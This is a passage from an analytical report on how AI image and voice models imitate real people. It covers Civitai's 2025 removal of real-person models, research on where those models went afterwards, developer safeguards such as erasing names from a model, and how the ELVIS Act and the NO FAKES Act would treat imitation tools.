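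Both law and payment companies played a part, but the payment companies seem to have set the deadline and probably determined how much was removed. A site worried only about the Take It Down Act could have deleted the sexual images and kept the rest. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because the payment companies may have been reacting to the same laws. In July another model-sharing site, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted models of celebrities and also blamed payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

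Civitai's rule was broader than any that a court has applied to imitation. Midler had to show that her voice was distinctive and widely known and that Ford's agency had copied it to sell a car. Civitai's rule required only that a model depict a real person, which a moderator can often tell from the model's title. Civitai also removed material that the law protects, including any model a satirist might have used to draw a senator. It said it was working with industry partners on ways to verify consent, which could allow some models to return.

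### Where the models went

Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, expected the ban to significantly hamper the making of non-consensual AI pornography, "at least temporarily". But users had started organising a rescue effort earlier in May, when Civitai first signalled changes, and the warning period gave them more time.

Users soon copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about 15 per cent of the 33,804 adapters counted in January, though Civitai's total had presumably grown by May. Hugging Face's policy already prohibited content published without the consent of the people in it. Wagner and Cetinic point out that enforcing such a policy depends on user reports and on moderation at a very large scale, so a model can stay up because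 nobody has noticed it.

Three studies from 2026 looked for displacement more broadly:

| Study | What the researchers examined | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 23,947 entries for harmful image models on eight sites, up to May 2026 | Only 935 of the entries advertised imitations of real people |
| Medeiros and colleagues | 282,154 comments on one 4chan board, June to November 2025 | The data start after the removal |
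| Cui and colleagues | 80,366 posts on another 4chan board, January to March 2026 | It can't show how many deleted models survived |

**Copying between sites.** In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched for image models advertised for purposes that hosting sites restrict, such as pornography, violence and the imitation of real people. The number of new entries peaked in April 2025. Most of that month's entries were on one archive, and 79 per cent of those had arrived from Civitai on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. The speed suggests that somebody copied them in bulk, before most uploaders could have decided to move. Over the whole study, 12 per cent of the entries were for models that the original site had banned but that remained available through the archive.

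The studies don't show that the supply fell by 97 per cent, from the 34,000 models of early 2025 to the 935 real-person entries. Wang and colleagues searched for a limited set of words taken from the sites' policies, and such a search would often miss an adapter whose title is only an actress's name. Their evidence is good on how fast files can move after a rule changes, but weak on how many models of real people were left.

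In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied a long-running discussion on 4chan, an anonymous message board, where people make and share sexual fakes. They labelled 400 posts by hand, then sorted the rest using keyword matching and software trained on the labelled posts. Mentions of models, adapters and other tools rose briefly in July and August 2025, about two months after Civitai removed models of real people.

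The researchers described this as possible displacement, and the data don't support a much stronger claim. Collection began on 9 June, so there is no figure for April or early May to compare with. A short rise in summer could also reflect a new tool or a busier forum. The researchers studied only text from one board, and more than 95 per cent of the posts were anonymous, so they could not check whether the posters had come from Civitai.

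The posts are more informative than the graph. In July one user wrote that Civitai's ban had forced people to make private replacements, and that models of two particular celebrities weren't available anywhere. This is direct evidence that some users moved and that the removal left gaps. Instruction guides that regulars shared in each new thread led to 156 adapters imitating 141 famous women. That is a small fraction of the old catalogue, and many of the guides had gone offline by the time the researchers finished their paper.

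Without a public library of models, people depend more on each other. Medeiros and colleagues counted 17,702 requests for pictures, of which only 62 received one in reply. The true number answered is probably higher, because the study counted only pictures posted as direct replies. Users could also learn to make the pictures themselves. Of the 71 named users who started posting fakes during the study, 40 (56 per cent) had earlier exchanged messages with someone who taught or shared tools. The researchers conclude that disrupting these teachers might deter more people than removing pictures. That is plausible, but they don't report how many of the users who never started had also talked to a teacher, so we can't tell whether 56 per cent is unusually high.

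Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of posts from a 4chan board where users ask others to make sexual fakes. The posts and the guides linked from them led to 4,216 models that could still be downloaded. The models' publishers described 1,451 of them as sexual, and nearly all of those came through a single archive. Of the models shared through that archive, 63 per cent had disappeared from their original site at least once but could still be downloaded.

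That 63 per cent comes to about 900 models. It doesn't measure the chance that a deleted model survives, because Cui and colleagues started from files that were still available and checked which ones had once been deleted. Files that vanished for good could not appear in their sample. If the archive had saved 900 deleted sexual models, the study would have reported 63 per cent whether sites had deleted 1,000 or 20,000. The figure also covers every kind of sexual model, and about 40 per cent of those in the study did not imitate a particular person.

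Even so, it is a serious finding for hosting sites that hundreds of sexual models were still circulating and in use after the original host no longer hosted them. Cui and colleagues reasonably conclude that it is better to stop such models from being published at all. They found that adapters for named people imitated 492 different women, again far fewer than the 8,243 people in Civitai's old catalogue, but the two counts are not comparable because theirs covers only links from one board over six weeks.

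The same study suggests that adapters are becoming less important to this kind of abuse. Of the 24,105 sexual fakes the researchers identified, 56 per cent depicted people who were not celebrities. The share was 60 per cent for videos. Newer tools can work from one ordinary photograph, so nobody needs to train an adapter of a classmate or post it on a public site. Earlier research had found that fewer than 5 per cent of targets were not celebrities, but part of the difference arises because one of the earlier sources was a marketplace that allowed only celebrity targets. The software that separated celebrities from others was right only 88 per cent of the time on a test set of 100 images, so the true share could be a little lower, or higher. Still, a large share of the victims are clearly private people, whom Civitai's removal of the models could hardly have helped.

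The evidence suggests that the removal partly worked. It made the largest public collection much harder to browse, but committed users saved some of it and rebuilt other parts. Popular files were presumably the most likely to survive, because more people had copies and more people wanted them.

### What a developer can do before release

If deletion comes too late, the developer of the original model might prevent some of the harm before anyone downloads that model. The main ways are to leave material out of the training data, erase a person from the finished model, and set licence terms.

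Leaving sexual images or identifiable people out of the training data has some effect on the released model. Cui and colleagues cite earlier tests in which Stable Diffusion models made sexual images from simple prompts but were worse at depicting specific named people without further training. Adapters easily make up for that weakness because, as Wagner and Cetinic note, users train them on their own pictures.

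The clearest example is an open-weight video model whose developers reported filtering inappropriate content out of its training data. Other people then retrained it, and Cui and colleagues attributed two-thirds of the sexual videos in their sample to that model. They relied on a commercial detector that examined five frames of each video, so the exact share is uncertain, but even with a moderate error rate, the filtering would still have failed to prevent the model's use for sexual videos.

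Models also change as people build on them. Wagner and Cetinic took the ten most downloaded complete models on Civitai, most of them descended from Stable Diffusion, and prompted each with "woman" and then "man". The women were mostly nude, while the men mostly wore professional clothes. The original Stable Diffusion models showed the same bias less strongly. The test was very small, with one starting point for every model, but it illustrates how little control the original developer has after release.

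**Erasing a name** is a more precise measure. An image model begins with random noise and removes a little of it at each step, with the prompt guiding what it removes. Write ε(x, p) for the noise that the model predicts in an unfinished picture x when the prompt is p. To erase a singer, the developer adjusts the model until, for many different pictures x,

ε_new(x, "photo of the singer") ≈ ε_old(x, "photo of a woman")

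while its predictions for unrelated prompts change as little as possible. Typing the singer's name then produces some woman or other, who should not look like her.

Erasure could help against a casual user who downloads the model and types a famous name, or on a service that runs the model for customers. It should do much less against an adapter, which brings in the singer's face from new photographs and doesn't need anything the original model learned about her. None of the studies of Civitai and 4chan tested a model from which a developer had erased a person, so they don't measure how long the effect lasts. Wang and colleagues do list "concept restoration", the recovery of something a developer has removed, among the known attacks on image models.

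They also tested the effect of retraining more generally. They gave 34 harmful prompts to 170 of the harmful models and the 18 original models behind them, and had an AI model score the pictures from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The originals averaged 3.07, and the retrained models averaged 3.42 on prompts that matched their advertised purpose. Because the originals were already producing fairly harmful pictures, the test is better evidence of how weak their safeguards were than of whether strong safeguards would withstand retraining.

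Licence terms work on businesses with a public address, but someone with an old copy of a model at home can ignore them. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, prohibited sexually explicit content from 31 July 2025. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that Stability AI's core models would be removed from Civitai's on-site generator on 30 July. Six months later, Cui and colleagues still attributed 42 per cent of the fully synthetic sexual images on the 4chan board they studied to the Stable Diffusion family.

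Developers might still gain something by making retraining slower and more expensive, even if they can't make it impossible. If a safeguard raised the time needed to make an adapter from 15 minutes to 15 hours, it would probably deter a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate. It would do little for a film star, because one determined person could spend the 15 hours and share the file. At Civitai's average of about 430 downloads a model, that is about two minutes of training per download. The safeguard would protect famous people only if hosting sites also refused the finished adapters. So far no such safeguard appears in the forum data, where the popular models are the ones that people can easily retrain.

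### What the studies did not measure

Nobody knows how many images people made with these models, before or after the removal. People could have made a few images or thousands from each of the fifteen million downloads, and use on a home computer isn't reported to anyone. The forum studies covered only what people chose to post in public.

The effect on casual users is even less visible. Someone who browsed Civitai out of curiosity and lost interest when the models were removed would leave no trace on 4chan, because the people who appear there are those who cared enough to look for the models elsewhere. Forum studies will therefore tend to find displacement even if most former users stopped using such models.

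A better study would compare adapters of real people, which Civitai removed, with adapters of fictional characters, most of which it kept. Researchers could count how often new pictures of real people and of fictional characters appeared on other sites in the months before and after May 2025. If both grew at the same rate, the removal probably made little difference. If pictures of real people grew more slowly, it probably worked, and the gap would give a rough estimate of how well. The researchers would need archived posts from before the removal, and they would have to leave out characters closely tied to one actor, since Civitai deleted those too.

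Commercial imitation, the main subject of publicity law, hardly appears in these studies, most of which set out to investigate sexual images. Only 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", and far fewer had an explicit tag, but uploaders had reasons to hide a sexual purpose, so the rest can't be assumed to be for fan art or advertising. None of the researchers checked whether advertisements were made with open-weight models. They studied only pictures and video, so their totals would not include a bank that cloned a singer's voice on its own computer.

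Civitai's removal of models of real people probably would not have stopped a company that wanted a particular celebrity's face in an advertisement. Such a company could train its own adapter and spend more money and time on it than the average hobbyist.

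## The ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES Act: laws aimed at the tools

When Civitai removed its models of real people, it cited the Take It Down Act and the European Union's AI Act. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which had been in force for almost a year, applied more directly to those models. Publicity law had mostly covered people who used an imitation, and covered those who helped them only if they did so knowingly. Someone who uploads an adapter for imitating an actress hasn't advertised anything with her likeness and may never have made a picture with the adapter. The ELVIS Act made supplying such a tool unlawful in itself, and the NO FAKES Act, a bill before the US Senate, would do the same nationwide.

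### Tennessee's clause on tools

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), or ELVIS Act, took effect on 1 July 2024. It applies to anyone who distributes or makes available software, a service or a device that mainly serves to produce the voice, photograph or likeness of a particular person who can be identified, if they know that this person has not authorised it.

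*The ELVIS Act*, a commentary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says the Tennessee law creates a "novel form of secondary liability". Such liability normally depends on someone else's wrong, such as a fake advertisement. But under the Tennessee law, a singer could sue over an adapter trained to imitate her voice before anyone had made a song with it.

Another clause covers anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the person has not authorised it, even if the use sells nothing. Midler lost under California's statute because the voice on the recording was Hedwig's. That argument would probably fail in Tennessee, because the Act defines "voice" to include a simulation. Latham & Watkins thinks the Act may even reach human sound-alikes.

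The law firm Proskauer noted soon after the Act passed that the scope of its tool clause was unclear and that no court had yet interpreted it. A plaintiff could argue that a voice-cloning service produces a particular person's voice with each use. But the same argument would cover a portrait camera, which exists to photograph particular, identifiable people. A more sensible reading is that the clause covers only tools built or adapted for a person chosen in advance.

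According to the *Tennessee* page of Rothman's Right of Publicity Roadmap, a violation is also a misdemeanour, and a plaintiff probably doesn't have to be a celebrity. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue too, even if the artist never gave it any publicity rights.

### What the federal bill would cover

Senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee introduced the current bill, S. 4591, on 20 May 2026. The Judiciary Committee approved an amended version on 18 June. The amended *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would give every individual a federal right to authorise digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness.

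The NO FAKES Act defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that is readily identifiable as a person's voice or visual likeness. The definition applies if the person did not actually perform or appear in the work, or if someone materially altered the fundamental character of a real performance.

This definition is narrower in some ways than court-made publicity law. It would not have covered Carter's imitation of Waits, which was not computer-generated, or Samsung's robot, which was not a realistic picture of Vanna White. It would also exclude a Suno song that shares only a singer's genre. The bill exempts sampling and remixing that the copyright holder has authorised, so it would not have helped Debra Laws either.

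The bill is much broader in another way, because it also covers noncommercial uses. A fan who posts a sea shanty in Taylor Swift's cloned voice would need her permission, even if the fan earns nothing from it.

A living person could license the right but not sell it outright, and creditors could not take it in a bankruptcy. A licence would last at most ten years and require a written agreement, signed by the person, with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. For someone under eighteen, the limit would be five years and a court would have to approve the licence. Lehrman's messages on Fiverr would have fallen far short of these requirements for licensing a clone.

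The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) still fears that ordinary people will sign away the rights to their likenesses. It joined the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups in a letter to the committee that gives the example of a background actor who signs a release on set. The rules on licences partly address this concern, since a vague release would be invalid. But they don't apply to a union contract that addresses replicas, and a producer could keep using an authorised replica after the licence expired. An actor who signed a specific but unfair licence at 25 would be free of it at 35, but films made under it could still be shown.

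The right would also survive death, initially for ten years. Heirs could renew it for five years at a time, up to seventy years after the death, if they kept using the person's likeness publicly. The Copyright Office would publish an online directory of registered rights, which providers could use directly in their filters. The directory would be a better source than the family complaints used for Sora, but registration would be voluntary for the first ten years, so many people who had died recently would be missing.

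### Which tools the bill would prohibit

Under the federal bill, it would be illegal to publish an unauthorised replica, and also to make certain products or services available to the public. A product or service would be illegal if it met any one of these tests:

1. It is primarily designed to produce replicas of one or more specifically identified people without authorisation.
2. It has little commercially significant use apart from producing such replicas.
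3. The supplier markets it as a tool for producing them, or knowingly works with someone else who does.

The tests follow the wording of a 1998 copyright law against devices that break copy protection. Congress wrote that law for devices with hardly any lawful use, and an adapter trained to imitate an actress without her consent is a fair modern equivalent.

If a tool meets none of the tests, its supplier is not liable, directly or as a helper, for replicas that other people publish with it. The bill therefore shifts liability towards makers of tools for imitating particular people and protects makers of general tools. A provider that ignores its own software's warning about a fake endorsement creates evidence against itself under ordinary aiding and abetting rules, but under the new federal right it would not be liable merely for supplying the service.

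In *NO FAKES, Real Censorship*, Inserra (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute writes that the bill would outlaw building any tool "capable of making" an unauthorised likeness. This is an overstatement, because capability alone is not enough. His warning about open-source projects is more persuasive when applied to the second test. A hobbyist's free voice-cloning program may have no commercially significant use at all, so a hostile lawyer could argue that it fails. A judge would probably reject this argument, since the program isn't for imitating any specific person, but the hobbyist may not be able to afford a lawyer to say so.

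Liability under the bill depends on knowledge, as it does in Tennessee. An ordinary person or company would be liable only if they knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that a replica was unauthorised or that a tool was prohibited. A site that mostly hosts users' uploads would be liable only after receiving a formal notice or court order, or after deliberately avoiding one.

### Four kinds of tool

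| Tool | ELVIS Act | NO FAKES Act |
|---|---|---|
| General hosted generator | Probably outside the tool clause | Not prohibited unless marketed for imitating specific people without permission |
| Adapter trained on one person without consent | Covered | Covered |
| General open-weight model | Probably outside the tool clause | Not prohibited unless marketed for imitating specific people without permission |
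| Site hosting adapters | Covered if it knows, subject to Section 230 | Liable if it ignores a notice |

Marketing is the main risk for providers of general hosted generators. A music service that told video creators to advertise "songs by" a named singer could fail the third test, even though its software makes all kinds of songs. The Presley estate's suit against Suno relies on the ELVIS Act. Suno's main purpose is not to imitate Presley, so the estate would probably do better with the clause on publishing an imitation.

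Lovo is a harder case. Its software was a general text-to-speech service, but each voice in the menu could count as a separate product, and the only function of "Kyle Snow" was to speak in Lehrman's voice. Lovo could reply that a voice under an invented name does not produce a replica of a "specifically identified" person. That phrase may mean that the supplier knows who the person is, or that customers do. If courts chose the second meaning, a company could avoid liability by renaming the voice, a loophole that Judge Oetken refused to create in New York.

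Both laws best fit an **adapter trained on one person**, because the uploader knows whom it depicts and usually knows that the person has not agreed. An individual who broke the federal law would owe at least $5,000 for each tool, so the Civitai account that uploaded 975 "Celebrity" models would owe nearly $4.9 million if all of them were realistic and unauthorised. The Tennessee clause also covers transmitting an adapter, even privately, so it could apply to someone who sends the file to a friend. Neither law applies to someone who makes an adapter at home and keeps it.

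The developer of a general open-weight model such as Stable Diffusion would not be liable under the NO FAKES Act even if other people later built thousands of adapters on it. This is reasonable, because the developer can't control what happens on other people's computers. But the bill therefore gives developers no reason to filter training data or erase names before release.

Both laws have a large gap. The newer tools that Cui and colleagues described can make a sexual fake of anyone from one ordinary photograph. Because these tools aren't designed for any specifically identified person, neither law's clause on tools clearly reaches them. The same is true of services that clone any voice from a short recording. The drafters targeted single-person adapters when people making fakes of private individuals were starting to use tools that don't need them.

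A site like Civitai before May 2025 would qualify for the NO FAKES Act's notice rule, since most of its adapters did not imitate real people. An actress would have to find each adapter that imitates her and send a notice, and the site would then have to remove it. If somebody uploaded the same file again, she would need to send another notice, because the bill requires sites to block repeat uploads of pictures and recordings that contain a replica, but not of tools that make replicas.

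A site whose primary function was to distribute prohibited tools would lose the protection of the notice rule, so it could be liable without receiving a formal notice. It could still escape liability by removing each tool as soon as feasible after learning what it was. Its fixed damages would be $25,000 for each tool, while a general site that made no good-faith effort to comply would owe $750,000. The bill's drafters presumably didn't intend the general site to owe more. A court could add punitive damages against a site that acted wilfully.

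A hosting site could apply the tool test to uploads more easily than a generator could apply the Midler test to prompts. The site would check whether a file exists to produce images of one identifiable person, and whether that person has signed a licence. The file's title often makes its purpose clear. For disguised files, the site could make twenty test pictures with each new adapter and check whether the same real face kept appearing. If the site received 16,000 adapters a month and each picture took five seconds, this would take about 440 hours of computing, which one graphics card could finish in under three weeks.

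### Notices and over-removal

The bill would also apply a notice system to ordinary pictures, videos and songs. The complaint must identify the person and the material, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and that none of the exclusions applies. A site that removes the material as soon as feasible keeps its protection from liability. It must also block later uploads that match the material's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies one particular file or recording. A new video with the same cloned face would therefore need a new notice. This duty is narrower than the one Inserra describes, which is to find everything containing the replica.

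The successful plaintiff could claim actual losses plus the defendant's profits, or these fixed sums if they were higher:

| Defendant | For each work with an unauthorised replica | For each prohibited tool |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Online service that made a good-faith effort to comply | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Online service that did not | $5,000 for each display or copy, up to $750,000 | $750,000 |
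| Other company | $25,000 | $25,000 |

NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, objects that the gap between $25,000 and $750,000 would push platforms to remove lawful material. If each viewing counts as a display, a clip would reach the $750,000 maximum after 150 views. But even the $25,000 sum would cause the same removals. If a clip earns a platform one dollar, a one-in-25,000 chance of paying $25,000 cancels the expected profit.

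More specifically, EFF correctly notes that the bill's text doesn't protect a platform's judgment about satire, parody or news. A platform that reasonably but wrongly believed a clip wasn't a digital replica would owe only actual damages, while one that reasonably believed a clip was satire would have no similar protection. But EFF's figure of $750,000 for a wrong guess is the worst case, since it applies only if the platform failed to make a good-faith effort.

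The Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026) presents the bill's procedure for restoring removed material as a safeguard for free speech. The person who posted the clip signs a counter-notice in front of a notary and explains why the clip is lawful. The platform can then restore it, but must wait at least fourteen days, and must take it down again if the complainant sues. It can also choose not to restore it. NetChoice calls the procedure unworkable, which seems fair for a joke about this week's news, since it may no longer be timely after two weeks.

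The penalty for false complaints is a stronger safeguard. Someone who knowingly misrepresented a clip would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider in good faith whether the clip was satire would count as knowing misrepresentation. A comedian could sue a senator's office that hadn't considered this. Few comedians would go to court over one sketch, though, and the platform would have no reason to wait for the result.

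Inserra compares the NO FAKES Act's takedown system with the copyright notice system, where studies have found that between 5 and 70 per cent of complaints were false or improper. That range is so wide that it is a poor basis for a forecast. He also reports that many companies remove the material without assessing it, which is more useful evidence because it shows how platforms respond to complaints. He objects, too, that a complainant could get a subpoena from a court clerk, without a judge's review, ordering the platform to identify an anonymous user. That would help a woman trying to find out who posted a fake of her, but a politician could use the same procedure against an anonymous critic.

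### News, satire and the closed list

The bill excludes replicas in genuine news, public affairs and sports reports, and in documentaries and biographical works unless they give the false impression of being authentic. It also excludes commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, as well as fleeting or negligible uses. None of these exclusions applies to sexually explicit material.

Inserra objects that the bill's list of exemptions is closed and worded more narrowly than the First Amendment. Satire must be "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest", and the target of a joke may well think it is neither. He cites Senator Peter Welch, a co-sponsor, who argued in committee that an AI advertisement attacking the Vermont congresswoman Becca Balint showed the need for the bill. Welch said the advertisement "was not satire". He may be right, but an attack on a politician's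 record is still criticism, which the bill also exempts. A nervous moderator could overlook that exemption, as a co-sponsor apparently did.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act has a similar list, but treats those uses as fair only as far as the First Amendment protects them. A court therefore has to decide the constitutional question every time, and software can make very little use of the list.

### Section 230

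Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996, generally prevents people from suing a website as the publisher of what its users post. The section makes an exception for laws "pertaining to intellectual property", but courts disagree about whether that includes state publicity laws.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), a publisher of adult photographs sued companies that provided hosting and payment services to websites it accused of using its pictures. The Ninth Circuit held that the exception covered only federal intellectual property law, because otherwise a website's protection would depend on many different state laws. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newsreader, had found a security-camera picture of herself in a dating advertisement on Facebook. The court held,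 by two votes to one, that the exception covered her state publicity claim because Congress had referred to "any law" and not just federal law.

An actress suing an adapter site under state law might therefore get past Section 230 in Philadelphia but not in Los Angeles. She might also get past it in Tennessee, where federal courts have assumed that the state's publicity statute counts as intellectual property law, according to the Right of Publicity Roadmap. She could sue the uploader anywhere, since Section 230 doesn't protect people from liability for their own posts.

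Section 230 is less useful to a company whose own software makes the imitation. It protects a service only from responsibility for information that someone else provided, and a cloned voice comes at least partly from the company's model.

The NO FAKES Act is labelled an intellectual property law for the purposes of Section 230. Since it would be a federal law, the label should apply even in the Ninth Circuit. Inserra regards this as a way around protections that Congress created to prevent over-removal. Hosting sites would keep some protection, but only if they responded to notices. The disagreement over state publicity claims would remain.

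### What would happen to state law

NetChoice complains that the NO FAKES Act would add federal rules on top of dozens of state ones. The sponsors describe it as overriding future state laws, and S&P Global (2026) reads it as keeping existing laws while overriding new ones. The bill's text mostly supports NetChoice on existing laws and only partly supports the sponsors on future ones.

The bill would override state claims over a person's voice and visual likeness rights that concern a digital replica "in an expressive work". It would preserve claims about digital replicas or tools that existed under state law on 2 January 2025. The ELVIS Act was in force by then, so it would survive in full, as would the New York statute that Lehrman and Sage relied on. States could also keep passing laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas.

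A state could probably still pass a new law against AI clones in advertisements, if an advertisement isn't an "expressive work". The bill doesn't define that term, and an advertising agency would argue that its commercials are expressive. Claims over human sound-alikes, such as Midler's, would continue because they don't involve a digital replica. A company operating nationwide would therefore have to comply with the federal law, every older state law, and perhaps some newer ones.

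### The bill in the Senate

The committee approved the bill by voice vote, but several members wanted changes. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported that the Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt and the Democrat Alex Padilla raised concerns, and that objections in committee were mostly about free speech. Lee said the bill must not "inadvertently chill free speech". Padilla thought the new version was much better but wanted its duties tailored to different kinds of business, such as music streaming and video games. Coons called it a "real compromise". TikTok, YouTube and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA support it.

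On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Cruz objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported that Cruz questioned whether the bill might cover satire from sites like The Onion, or the kind of AI images President Trump shares. Blackburn replied that it wouldn't threaten free speech and was aimed at scams that would clearly be illegal offline. Coons said it had already been through hearings and committee amendments, and called it the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

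Cruz's Onion example is a weak reading of the exclusions, which plainly cover satire, but a reasonable prediction of how a platform would respond to a complaint. Cruz and Blackburn had also fallen out over whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI, so free speech may not have been his only reason for objecting. He said he was happy to work with her, and he had supported the bill in committee. His objection left the bill waiting for a vote of the full Senate. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

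### The four requests

Both laws would make the bank liable for publishing the **bank advertisement** in a named singer's voice. Under the federal bill, a caption saying that AI made the voice would be no defence. Neither law would clearly require a general generator to refuse the request, but a careful provider would still ask for the singer's permission, because older state rules on helping with a violation would still apply. The bill would make that permission easier to check, since the provider could ask for a signature, a date within the past ten years and a description of the use that mentions bank advertising.

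"Gravelly-voiced blues singer" describes a style, which the bill's definition of a replica excludes. If the song happened to sound just like Waits, the user would not be liable for posting it unless they knew, or avoided knowing, that it was an unauthorised replica of him. The bill also exempts purely coincidental resemblance, but only to someone who lacks public recognition or whose voice or likeness has no commercial value. Waits has public recognition and a commercially valuable voice, so a user who learned of the resemblance would have to take the song down.

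The satirical sketch of a senator would be lawful under the NO FAKES Act, and the generator could make it without any risk under the new federal right. But if the comedian posted it and the senator's staff complained ten days before an election, the platform would probably remove it. Even if the comedian found a notary the same afternoon, the fourteen-day wait would keep the sketch offline until after the vote.

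Both laws improve on the Midler rule for a private person whose voice is cloned, because they don't require fame. But a service that clones any voice isn't a prohibited tool, and returning the clone to the person who uploaded the recording probably doesn't make it available to the public. Neither law would therefore require a live consent check, which would protect the speaker best. The federal bill would apply if the user posted the clone online or put it in a scam advertisement, but not if the user called the speaker's grandmother with it, because a call to one person isn't public.
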